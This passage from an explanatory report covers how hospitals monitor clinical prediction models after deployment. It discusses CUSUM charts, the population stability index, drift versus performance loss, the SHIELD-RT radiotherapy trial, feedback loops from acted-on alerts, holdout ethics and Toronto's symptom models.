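Real counts vary from week to week, so the signal would come after about four weeks on average. If the true rate stayed at 5%, chance alone would cause a signal only about once in several thousand weeks. A rule based on single weeks would need a limit of 14 disagreements to produce so few false signals, and would take about eight weeks on average to detect the rise to 10 a week.

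A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false ones. If h were halved to 4.35, a steady 10 disagreements would cause a signal in week two, but there would be a false warning every two to three years. That may be acceptable for one tool, but a hospital with 50 tools would get about 20 false warnings a year. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends first setting an acceptable rate of false warnings, then choosing the chart that detects important changes soonest.

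In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating a daily performance score that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.05.

| h | k | Average delay | Average time between false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SD | 0.6 SD | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| 5 SD | 0.6 SD | 37 days | 1,251 days |
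| 4 SD | 1 SD | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 SD | 1 SD | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The change in this simulation was 0.6 SD. With k at 1 SD, the chart subtracts more each day than the change adds, so S tends to fall back to zero even after performance has dropped. Only a run of unusually bad days can then trigger a warning, which is why the delay is so much longer in the last two rows. Setting k too high can nearly eliminate false warnings but delay real ones so long that the chart is of little use to the hospital.

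In July 2026 the same group, half of whose 2024 authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published a study of mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tracked the share of examinations that a cancer detection model classified as negative, which can be calculated without knowing who has cancer. When an abrupt drift moved the daily share by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected it after 5 days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. With about 40 examinations a day and parameters chosen for a short delay, the researchers expected almost no false alarms within 60 days.

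A change of 1.5 standard deviations is larger in percentage points when there are fewer patients. If a model calls 84% of examinations negative, the standard deviation of the daily share is about 6 percentage points with 40 examinations a day, so 1.5 standard deviations is about 9 points. With 400 examinations a day, it is less than 3 points. A small clinic could therefore match the five-day delay only when the change was much larger. To detect smaller changes, it would need to pool its results over a longer period.

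A signal also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. In the 2024 study, Prathapan and colleagues applied a noise-reducing filter to mammograms from women without cancer, and the model's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. The chart detected the change within about three days at its fastest setting. Fewer false positives are an improvement, but the filter might also have hidden tumours, which the experiment could not test because it included no women with cancer.

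CUSUM needs a reliable starting period. Staff calculate the target and standard deviation from early data, so if the tool was already performing badly then, bad performance becomes the baseline. *AIM-CU*, a free program from the FDA's imaging and software research division (DIDSR), calculates the chart's settings from an acceptable false alarm rate and estimates how long the chart would take to detect a change of a given size.

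### The population stability index

Banks have long had the same problem as hospitals, because they learn only months or years later which borrowers fail to repay. To check in the meantime whether their applicants have changed, they use the population stability index (PSI), and developers of medical AI have borrowed it. The calculation divides patients into groups, for example by age or predicted risk, and compares the share in each group with the share in a reference period:

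PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

Here q_j is the share of reference patients in group j, and P_j is the share of current patients in that group. The index is zero if every group's share is unchanged, and any difference raises it, whether the share grew or shrank. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small or moderate one, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, attribute these cut-offs to Lewis, who proposed them for credit scoring. They are rules of thumb. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use them without reference to how often they cause false warnings or miss real changes.

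These error rates depend heavily on sample size, and a short derivation shows why. For small changes, ln(P_j / q_j) is close to (P_j − q_j) / q_j, so

PSI ≈ Σ (P_j − q_j)² / q_j.

Multiplying this by the number of current patients, m, gives Pearson's chi-square statistic. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the statistic's average is the number of groups minus one. With ten groups, the index therefore averages about 9/m by chance.

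Without any drift, a clinic with 100 patients a month would have an average population stability index (PSI) of about 0.09, and its PSI would exceed the 0.1 cut-off in more than a third of months. With 10,000 patients a month, chance would push the index above 0.0017 in only 5% of months, so a real change could raise it to many times that value and still leave it far below 0.1. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, describe the same pattern in banking, where fixed cut-offs indicate that a new model is needed too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

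The Penn mortality model, whose alarm rate fell from 34.7% to 28.2% during the pandemic, shows what a large sample can hide. With only two groups, visits above and below the alert threshold, the index is

(0.282 − 0.347) × ln(0.282/0.347) + (0.718 − 0.653) × ln(0.718/0.653) ≈ 0.02.

That value counts as no important change, although it is more than 200 times the value that chance would exceed in 5% of comparisons if all visits were independent. Using more groups could give a higher value, but a team that applied the usual cut-offs to the alarm rate would have seen nothing wrong.

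Replacing the cut-offs with a test of statistical significance creates the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. A standard test finds the change statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few people would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. They suggest measuring the size of a change in ways that do not depend on the number of customers. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* recommends choosing a cut-off to suit each use rather than adopting a common one.

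The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not in the other. This would happen whenever a new diagnosis code or drug appears in a hospital's records, and the hospital would have to merge groups or adjust the formula.

### Data change and performance loss are separate questions

A correct warning about drift does not show whether the model has become worse. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, built a model from emergency department records in Western Australia for 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. For the patients' main complaint, one of the model's most important inputs, the PSI exceeded the usual warning threshold of 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters.

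The model's AUROC averaged 0.875 over those years, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the original data, but its calibration got worse. The average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. As a result, the hospital's forecasts of how many beds it needed would have been wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Regular retraining reduced the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds. Most of the decline in calibration came between 2020 and 2022, but the index was not useful for identifying the timing because it was already high in 2018.

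Data can change without making a model perform worse. The change may affect an input that has little influence on the predictions, or it may bring in more patients of a kind for whom the model works equally well. Two changes can also cancel out. If patients are older, which raises their predicted risk, but have had fewer recent admissions, which lowers it, the average prediction may stay the same. Such changes are still worth investigating, since the errors may not cancel out for every group of patients.

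Drift can also reduce a model's performance on some tasks and not others. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a drift score for chest X-ray software that needs no confirmed diagnoses. When the score was above its warning threshold, the software's AUROC for a collapsed lung stayed within three standard deviations of its reference value in all time windows, compared with 81% of windows for fluid in the lungs and only 5% for an enlarged heart. Even when the score was below the threshold, the AUROC for an enlarged heart was outside that range in 29% of windows. A single score for the whole tool therefore did not reliably show which of its findings doctors could still trust.

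In other cases, a change in the patients makes the model perform worse overall. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) increased the share of women aged 80 or over, and of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, in a simulated stream of mammograms. The model worked less well for both groups, so its overall sensitivity fell. It fell quickly even when the share of the oldest women increased only slightly. A CUSUM chart of sensitivity detected the decline, but plotting it required knowing which women had cancer.

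Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring should therefore use two separate hypothesis tests. One asks whether the data have changed between an earlier period 0 and a later period 1:

H₀: p₀ = p₁ against H₁: p₀ ≠ p₁

Here p is the distribution of the patients' data. The other test asks whether performance M, such as accuracy or sensitivity, has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

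H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Each test should have a stated rate of false warnings (type I errors) and of missed changes (type II errors). In one scheme, a hospital first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests performance, and if performance has fallen, it looks for the patients most affected. This saves effort because the hospital collects outcomes only when there is some reason for concern.

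Testing in this order can miss concept drift, which can leave the inputs unchanged. The first test then finds nothing, and the hospital never runs the performance test. Dolin and colleagues include a separate test for concept drift, but it also uses outcomes. A hospital would therefore still have to test performance at fixed intervals, whether or not the first test finds a change.

The performance test also assumes that the model is fine unless the data show otherwise, so a hospital with few outcomes will usually fail to detect a real decline. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a hospital needs about 300 patients with the event in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false warning and τ set to zero. At an event rate of 9%, that requires about 3,400 patients per period. If the hospital tolerates a fall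 of up to 5 percentage points, the same decline is harder to distinguish from an acceptable one, and the numbers rise to about 1,200 events and 13,500 patients. In a smaller hospital, a non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Dolin and colleagues suggest ways to detect drift with fewer outcomes. A hospital could have staff review only the cases whose true outcomes would be most informative. It could also substitute an earlier event for a later outcome, such as readmission within 30 days for an outcome at 90 days, although the link between the two may change. Their tests assume that patients within each period are independent of each other. Repeated visits by the same cancer patients break this assumption and make chance differences look more significant than they are.

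Choosing τ is a clinical decision, and some teams have chosen a generous value. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes an oncology model that ran in silent deployment for 77 days. The model can stay in use only if its AUROC falls by no more than 0.10. PREDICT's overestimates and the missed deaths at Penn would not have broken this rule, because AUROC barely changed in either case. A limit on calibration or sensitivity would have been more useful. Even these limits need careful interpretation once clinicians act on the alerts, because an alert that prevents the predicted event looks like a false alarm.

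### How repeated tests produce false warnings

A test with a 5% error rate sends a false warning in one of 20 comparisons on average when nothing has changed. If a hospital tests one input every week for a year, it can expect 2.6 false warnings, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Testing ten inputs weekly at four hospitals would require 2,080 tests a year, about 104 of which would give false warnings. The staff responsible for the model might then develop alert fatigue and stop investigating the warnings.

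The simplest way to limit false warnings is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 40 tests a week, each would need a significance level of 0.125% to keep the weekly risk of any false warning to at most 5%. This makes real changes much harder to detect, especially at small sites. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of warnings that are false. A team that can investigate ten warnings a month may accept that one of them is false in exchange for more sensitive tests.

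CUSUM partly avoids the problem because its limit already accounts for weekly checks. The mammography study's figure of 293 days between false alarms is for a single chart, updated daily. A hospital that ran 40 such charts would get a false alarm about once a week.

Staff can also run fewer tests by choosing a few measures in advance. The alarm rate and the share of missing inputs have obvious consequences for patients, while testing every variable in a health record mostly adds chances for error. Tracking too few measures, however, can leave drift undetected. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which examined the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, found that performance alone is a poor proxy for data drift. A team that tracks only performance can miss a change in its patients that has not yet affected it.

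### FAMOS: monitoring chest X-ray software without confirmed diagnoses

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried several of these methods together in two NHS trusts in the United Kingdom. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures. The platform belongs to the London company Newton's Tree, where the study's first and last authors work. The platform tracked two commercial tools that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays, using 898 past images from one trust and 564 from the other. The monitoring did not use confirmed diagnoses.

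To check the inputs, the researchers converted each image into a list of numbers with an existing AI model and measured how far each image lay from the average. They flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust. Most had visible problems such as poor positioning, implants or artefacts, so the method can find images that need a second look. The number flagged is less informative about drift, because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images and so would have flagged a little under 10% of them however good they were.

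For the outputs, they used a CUSUM chart that adjusts for the mix of patients. A simple model first estimates the probability p that a tool will report a given abnormality in a patient of that age and sex. The chart then weighs the evidence that the odds of a report have doubled:

- If the tool reports the abnormality, the sum rises by ln(2 / (1 + p)).
- If it doesn't, the sum falls by ln(1 + p).

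With p = 10%, a report adds 0.60 and its absence subtracts 0.10. With p = 40%, a report adds 0.36, because it is more expected. An older group of patients with more abnormalities therefore does not trigger a warning by itself. A second chart is used to detect a halving of the odds. The researchers simulated 5,000 series without drift for each abnormality and set the limits so that about 5% of these series would cause a false alarm.

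Most charts showed no drift, but four crossed their limits. One tool reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two changes in the aorta less often, and the other reported masses in the middle of the chest more often. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. Two tools with 20 abnormalities each would need 80 charts, and if each chart had a 5% chance of a false signal, about four would cross their limits by chance alone. Neither company updated its software during the study, and without confirmed diagnoses, nobody can tell whether any of the four signals reflected a real problem.

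These results come from the first trust only, because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late. They therefore could not compare inputs or outputs between hospitals, the kind of comparison that gave the breast cancer study its strongest argument for separate agents. Hospitals that monitor a tool need to keep records long enough to investigate a warning, and 30 days is too short for outcomes that take months.

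FAMOS also tracked how often people agreed with the software. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected its findings for 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement showed no upward trend at the first trust. At the second, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% with each session, raising the estimated rate from 70% at the start to about 83% after ten sessions. The rise might be automation bias, or the readers might have learned when the software was right.

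The two groups also worked under different conditions. The readers at the second trust were trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work, while those at the first were experienced radiographers with dedicated time. None of the eight readers' results crossed the limits on an individual CUSUM chart, so the rise was visible only when the researchers analysed the group as a whole. To find out whether the trainees were relying on the software too much, a hospital would have to include some cases that it knows the software gets wrong.

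## Extra visits during radiotherapy at Duke, and how a successful alert can look like drift

A model is harder to monitor once clinicians act on its alerts, because good care changes the outcomes that staff would use to check the model. A randomised study at Duke University's cancer centre in North Carolina allows this effect to be measured. Every patient in the randomised groups had a high predicted risk, but only half received extra clinic visits as a result.

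### The SHIELD-RT study

Between 10% and 20% of people who have outpatient radiotherapy need acute care, meaning an emergency department visit or an unplanned hospital admission. In *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)*, Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2020) tested whether a second weekly clinic visit could prevent some of these events in high-risk patients. They included adult outpatient courses of radiotherapy that started between January 7 and June 30, 2019, except total body irradiation. They had to exclude courses that began during three weeks when Duke's data platform was offline.

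The model used gradient-boosted trees, like the mortality model at Penn, to estimate the risk of acute care during treatment. Its inputs were the patient's earlier health record, the radiation prescription and any planned chemotherapy. The researchers trained it on radiotherapy courses from 2013 to 2016 and did not change it during the study. They chose a risk threshold of 10% based on clinical judgement, the available staff and the Youden index, which is highest at the threshold with the greatest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

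The model flagged 361 of 963 courses (37.5%). Two doctors had opted out of the study and some patients finished treatment before the weekly model run, which left 311 courses for the randomised comparison. One group had the usual weekly visit, and the clinicians did not know the model had flagged these patients. The other group had a mandatory second visit each week and knew the reason for it. Doctors could add further visits in either group.

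| | One visit a week | Two visits a week |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | 157 | 154 |
| Median predicted risk | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| Acute care during radiotherapy | 35 (22.3%) | 19 (12.3%) |
| Hospital admission | 24 (15.3%) | 10 (6.5%) |
| Emergency department visit | 15 (9.6%) | 10 (6.5%) |
| Acute care up to 15 days after treatment | 51 (32.5%) | 34 (22.1%) |

The second visit prevented acute care in about one in ten flagged courses, but the 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 18.3 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Natesan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Cost Reductions with Machine Learning-Directed Evaluations during Radiation Therapy*, found that total medical costs were also lower, and called for further study of whether other hospitals would have the same savings.

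Because the model had selected the patients in both groups, the study shows that extra visits help patients the model flags, but not that the model selects patients better than a doctor or a simpler formula would. Clinicians also estimated the risk for 145 of the patients with two visits. Their median estimate was 10%, though they knew the model had estimated each of these patients' risk at 10% or more.

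Only 2.7% of the 602 unflagged courses involved acute care. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted these patients' visits within the Duke system but asked only the randomised patients about care elsewhere.

### Staff time

Running the model took more staff time than the extra visits. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022) reports that a medical physics resident spent a median of 5 hours a week extracting data. The lead investigator spent another 1.5 hours running the model, randomising patients and sending alerts. This adds up to about 143 hours over the 22 weeks in which the data platform worked. The 444 completed extra visits took a median of 5 minutes each, or roughly 37 hours of clinicians' time in total.

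Much of the extraction work arose because the data came from software that Duke's staff used for scheduling, not prediction. Its label "final treatment" could mean the last session of a long course or the only session of a short one, so someone had to check which patients were starting treatment. Staff also had to review unsigned prescriptions for additional radiation, because doctors no longer intended to give some of them. The team then entered each alert by hand in the radiotherapy software and emailed the clinicians.

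Patients completed 444 of the 557 planned extra visits (79.7%). Most of the rest were apparently missed because staff overlooked an alert or the patient forgot. A hospital needs to record missed visits to interpret its monitoring data. If the completion rate dropped from 80% to 40%, more flagged patients would probably need acute care, even if the model hadn't changed and patients were no sicker.

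The three weeks without data are another reason for a model warning. Patients who started treatment during those weeks could not receive an alert, and a chart of the model's accuracy would not have shown the gap.

### Why fewer emergencies look like a worse model

Duke had 167 unflagged courses for every 100 flagged ones. This table uses the study's event rates for both groups, first assuming that all flagged patients are seen once a week and then twice a week.

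| | One visit a week | Two visits a week |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged courses with acute care, per 100 | 22.3 | 12.3 |
| Unflagged courses with acute care, per 167 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| PPV | 22.3% | 12.3% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 83% | 74% |
| Apparent specificity | 68% | 65% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns, but when a visit prevents an event, the patient counts as a false positive in the hospital's data instead of a true positive. Staff who expected a PPV of 22% and saw 12% would have good reason to suspect drift, because a large fall in the underlying event rate would look much the same.

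The study itself shows a milder version of this effect. The AUROC was 0.851 for courses with the usual weekly visit and 0.820 for all courses, including those with two weekly visits. The model also appeared to overestimate risk in the group with two visits, although the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation of stronger effects. The researchers took an existing model and changed some flagged patients' outcomes from bad to good, as if clinicians had treated them successfully. The AUROC fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions were as good as before.

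Effective treatment can also hide real drift. Suppose Duke's patients became sicker, so that 36% of those flagged would need acute care with one weekly visit. If the second visit still cut the risk by 45%, the observed rate would be about 20%, close to the original 22%. A monitor that compared these two figures would give no warning, even though the model now underestimated the risk.

If an alert leads clinicians to withhold useful treatment, the harm can make the model look accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Some stem-cell transplant patients who might have lived with the treatment then die, and their deaths appear to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*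 shows mathematically when this can happen, and finds that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients may be a sign that the model is helping.

### What happens after retraining

A team that mistakes the benefit of extra visits for drift may retrain the model on the new outcomes. At Duke, the visits cut the risk of acute care by about 45%. A patient with a 15% risk under usual care would have a risk of about 8% with two visits a week, and a model retrained on such patients would predict the lower figure. The next similar patient would then fall below the 10% threshold, get no extra visits and again face a 15% risk.

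If the visits reduce every patient's risk by the same proportion, this would happen to anyone with a usual-care risk between 10% and 18%. The median predicted risk in the randomised groups was 19.4%, so a little under half of the flagged patients could lose their alerts. Retraining again on data from the period without extra visits might then restore them.

Repeated retraining can also produce risk scores that are stable but unhelpful. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors give more treatment to patients with higher scores, this patient's score may stabilise at 30%. The patient then gets a milder treatment than the untreated risk warrants, and the true risk stays at 30%. The model looks well calibrated because its prediction matches the outcome it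 helped cause.

Models used in the same hospital can also distort each other's data. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises simulations in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% if the hospital already used a kidney injury model. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

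### Keeping a randomised group without alerts

The most direct remedy is to withhold the alert from a random group of flagged patients and monitor the model on their outcomes. The group with one weekly visit in SHIELD-RT was such a group. The hospital can also check whether the alerts still help by comparing these patients with those whose clinicians received alerts.

The cost depends on the size of the group. At the 2019 rate, Duke's model would flag about 850 courses a year. This table assumes that the extra visits prevent acute care in 10% of flagged courses.

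| Share of flagged courses without extra visits | Courses a year | 95% margin of error for PPV | Additional courses with acute care a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | ± 9 points | 9 |
| 25% | 213 | ± 6 points | 21 |
| 50% | 427 | ± 4 points | 43 |

Withholding alerts for even the smallest group would lead to about nine avoidable episodes of acute care a year, and the result would still be imprecise. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm from this approach need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would then mean four times the harm, or half as much per patient. Hospitals that pool their patients could therefore withhold fewer alerts each, provided that the model works similarly at all of them.

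Staff also have to weight the comparison group correctly. *Community-Based Health System Validation of the SHIELD-RT Machine Learning Model*, by Elia, Benson and colleagues, reports that the model's sensitivity in SHIELD-RT was 69.8%, well below the 83% calculated above. The lower figure appears to come only from courses with one weekly visit. That sample includes all the unflagged courses but leaves out the 154 flagged courses with two visits, so it has too few true positives. Giving the remaining flagged courses more weight to account for those left out raises the sensitivity to about 83%.

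### Silent periods

A hospital could instead return to silent deployment for part of each year. Four weeks at Duke would cover about 66 flagged courses. Six or seven of them would involve acute care that the extra visits could have prevented. The margin of error for PPV would be about 12 percentage points with 50 courses and still about 10 with 66.

This is simpler to organise than randomisation, but the hospital would learn nothing about drift between silent periods. It could not tell whether a difference between the periods came from the alerts or from a change in the patients. Clinicians who have used the model for years may have learned which patients it tends to flag, and may keep seeing them more often while the alerts are off.

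A silent test before launch, by contrast, cannot estimate how a model's performance will change once doctors act on its predictions, as *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions* acknowledges for a heart failure model.

### Statistical adjustment

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change outcomes, describes monitoring with ordinary hospital data as an alternative when withholding alerts is difficult. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) examine one way to do this, monitoring only untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment cannot have changed.

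AUROC and overall error rates are misleading in this group, because clinicians mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. Feng and colleagues instead compare predicted with observed risk among untreated patients who have the same prediction, using a version of the CUSUM chart. They show that this works if either of two conditions holds:

- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom clinicians treat would have had the same event rate without treatment as those they leave untreated. The comparison can also take other recorded factors into account.
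- **Time-constant selection bias:** untreated patients may be healthier or sicker for reasons missing from the record, but the size of this difference does not change over time.

The method needs some untreated patients at every level of risk. In one simulation, clinicians trusted the model so much that they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect it. If Duke made two visits mandatory for all flagged patients, almost nobody in the untreated group would have a predicted risk above 10%. Patients who missed their extra visits would be a poor substitute, since some might have missed them because they were already in hospital.

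Clinicians' reactions to a failing model can also break the second condition. In another simulation, clinicians began to rely more on their own unrecorded observations just as the model deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this exact timing unlikely.

A related method gives more weight to the kinds of patients whom clinicians rarely leave untreated. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, apply it to a model that predicts hospital readmission. In simplified form, the PPV without extra treatment is

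PPV₀ ≈ (1/n) × Σ (U_i × Y_i / p_i)

Here n is the number of flagged patients. U_i is 1 if patient i had no extra treatment, Y_i is 1 if patient i had the event, and p_i is the probability that a patient like i would go without extra treatment. In SHIELD-RT, p was one half, so each of the 35 events in the group with one weekly visit counts twice. This gives 70/311, or 22.5%, close to the 22.3% observed in that group.

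Outside a randomised study, staff have to estimate p from past decisions. If clinicians leave only one in 50 patients of a certain kind untreated, an event in one of those untreated patients counts as 50, so the result can vary widely by chance. Such wide variation becomes more likely as the model becomes more accurate and clinicians follow it more closely.

The 2023 study compared several monitoring methods in simulations. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a rise in risk across all patients, but only because the observed PPV had already dropped when the hospital began to use the model. In other scenarios, it was among the slowest. The most sensitive method checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients, such as a predicted risk of 80% where the true risk was 60%. Randomised data made detection faster only in some cases, and the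 researchers judged that the check for extreme predictions could reasonably use ordinary hospital data instead.

That would avoid withholding alerts, but it depends on conditional exchangeability, which the hospital cannot verify from its own records. A warning may also mean that the model was never well calibrated for a small group of patients, rather than that it has become worse.

Hospitals may first want to know whether their alerts change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes an algorithm that tests this by intervening in a set number of cases. Staff can repeat the test later, since the effect of an alert may change too.

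### The ethics of withholding a useful alert

Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which option is better. Before the SHIELD-RT trial, nobody knew whether the extra visits would help. If Duke withheld them from a new group today, it would deny those patients care that the trial found useful. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept that equipoise no longer exists in such a case. But they argue that a hospital must also consider the harm to later patients if it keeps an ageing model or retrains it on distorted data.

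Chislett and colleagues contrast two models. SPARRA, a Scottish score, estimates the risk of emergency admission within a year, and family doctors use it as one factor among many. Withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm, so it may be acceptable to withhold scores from a randomly chosen group. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts clinicians to sepsis, which can kill within hours, and the patients may be too ill to consent. Chislett and colleagues consider it unethical to withhold these alerts, even with consent.

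Duke's model falls between these two. Patients at Duke still see their oncologist every week and can have more visits if the doctor thinks they need them. But the expected harm would come much sooner than with SPARRA, because within weeks about one in ten flagged patients would need acute care that a second visit could have prevented.

Asking patients for consent would respect their choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. Withholding alerts from whole clinics would treat patients at the same clinic equally, but their care would depend on where they live. Withholding alerts without consent could also damage trust in the health system. SHIELD-RT did not require informed consent because Duke ran it as a quality improvement study.

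Random selection is easiest to defend when a clinic cannot offer extra visits to every patient the model flags, for example because it limits the number of alerts. A lottery among patients with similar risks near the cut-off would then create a comparison group without reducing the number of visits. However, it would show how the model performs only for patients near the cut-off, not for those at highest risk.

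### Validation at other hospitals

In 2025, the team presented a test of the model on more than 22,000 past courses of radiotherapy at two more cancer centres. *Machine learning model predicts which radiotherapy patients are most vulnerable* (Radiology Business) gives the results for each site. Elia and colleagues later tested the model on 1,047 courses in a community health system.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Community system |
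|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.755 |
| Sensitivity at 10% threshold | 54.6% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Specificity at 10% threshold | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Acute care in flagged courses | 13.9% | 16.5% | 23.3% |
| Acute care in unflagged courses | 2.8% | 3.7% | 5.0% |

The AUROC was lower than Duke's 0.851 at all three. Successful alerts cannot explain this, because the researchers ran the model on old records and no clinician had acted on its predictions. The patients, treatments or records probably differed from Duke's. The model still separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but at the 10% threshold it missed more than four in ten of those who needed acute care.

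In *Machine Learning Holds Promise for Predicting Acute Care Risk*, an article for the American Society for Radiation Oncology, Wu notes that the two-centre validation was retrospective. A retrospective test can show whether the model identifies patients at risk, but not whether a second weekly visit would keep them out of hospital. That also depends on how much care these patients already receive, whether staff have time for the visits, and whether the clinic can treat the problems it finds.

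Even if the visits reduced risk by the same 45% as at Duke, the benefit per patient would be smaller where fewer flagged patients need acute care. To prevent acute care in one course, about 16 flagged courses at the first site and 14 at the second would need extra visits, compared with 10 at Duke. In *Multi-institutional validation of machine learning algorithms to predict and reduce acute care*, Hong, Feng and colleagues describe their work at several hospitals as a platform for a future randomised trial, which could test the visits.

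## Limiting the number of alarms during drug treatment in Ontario

Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto has built models that estimate, before each intravenous cancer treatment, which patients will soon feel worse. The Toronto team set its risk threshold based on how many alerts clinicians could handle, whereas Penn and Duke both chose a predicted risk of 10%. Toronto's approach keeps the workload predictable but affects which symptoms clinicians hear about.

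### Nine symptom models and a 10% alarm rate

Cancer patients in Ontario regularly rate nine symptoms from 0 to 10 on the Edmonton Symptom Assessment Scale: pain, fatigue, drowsiness, nausea, loss of appetite, shortness of breath, depression, anxiety and general well-being. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, trained a separate model for each symptom. Each model estimates the probability that the patient's rating will worsen by at least 3 points within 30 days of a treatment. An increase from 2 to 5, for example, takes a patient from mild to moderate symptoms.

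The models use gradient boosting, like those at Penn and Duke, and take 218 inputs, including earlier symptom ratings, drug doses and blood tests. The researchers trained them on 2,269 patients with cancers of the airways or digestive tract who started treatment between 2014 and September 2017, and tested them on 960 patients who started later. AUROC ranged from 0.66 for shortness of breath to 0.73 for drowsiness, so the models rank patients only moderately well.

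The team first considered raising alarms for 10% of treatments. Its oncologists felt that this would identify high-risk patients without taking too much time or causing alert fatigue. They relied on judgement, since nobody had measured how many alerts the clinics could handle. A fixed risk threshold would have made the workload harder to predict, because some symptoms worsen more often than others. In the training data, deterioration followed 7.7% to 13.7% of treatments, depending on the symptom.

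For nausea, the 10% alarm rate corresponded to a predicted risk of 22.9%. Nausea worsened after 9.2% of treatments overall and after 28.5% of those with an alert (the PPV). The alerts preceded 34.5% of all deteriorations (the sensitivity). For 10,000 treatments, these figures give the following counts:

| | Nausea worsened | Nausea did not worsen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 317 | 796 | 1,113 |
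| No alert | 603 | 8,284 | 8,887 |
| Total | 920 | 9,080 | 10,000 |

For each correct alarm, the model raises about two and a half false ones, and it misses almost two-thirds of the deteriorations. An alarm is still informative, because nausea worsened after only 6.8% of the treatments without one. The counts imply an alarm rate of 11.1% instead of exactly 10%, perhaps because several treatments had the same predicted risk at the cut-off.

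All of these figures leave out patients who did not fill in the questionnaire. At Princess Margaret, a symptom rating was missing before or after about 42% of treatments. Yuan and colleagues found that patients with and without ratings had broadly similar characteristics, but some people may have skipped the questionnaire because they felt too ill. The models also exclude patients whose symptom is already severe (rated 7 or more), so a clinic would need another way to notice them.

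### Dividing the alerts among nine symptoms

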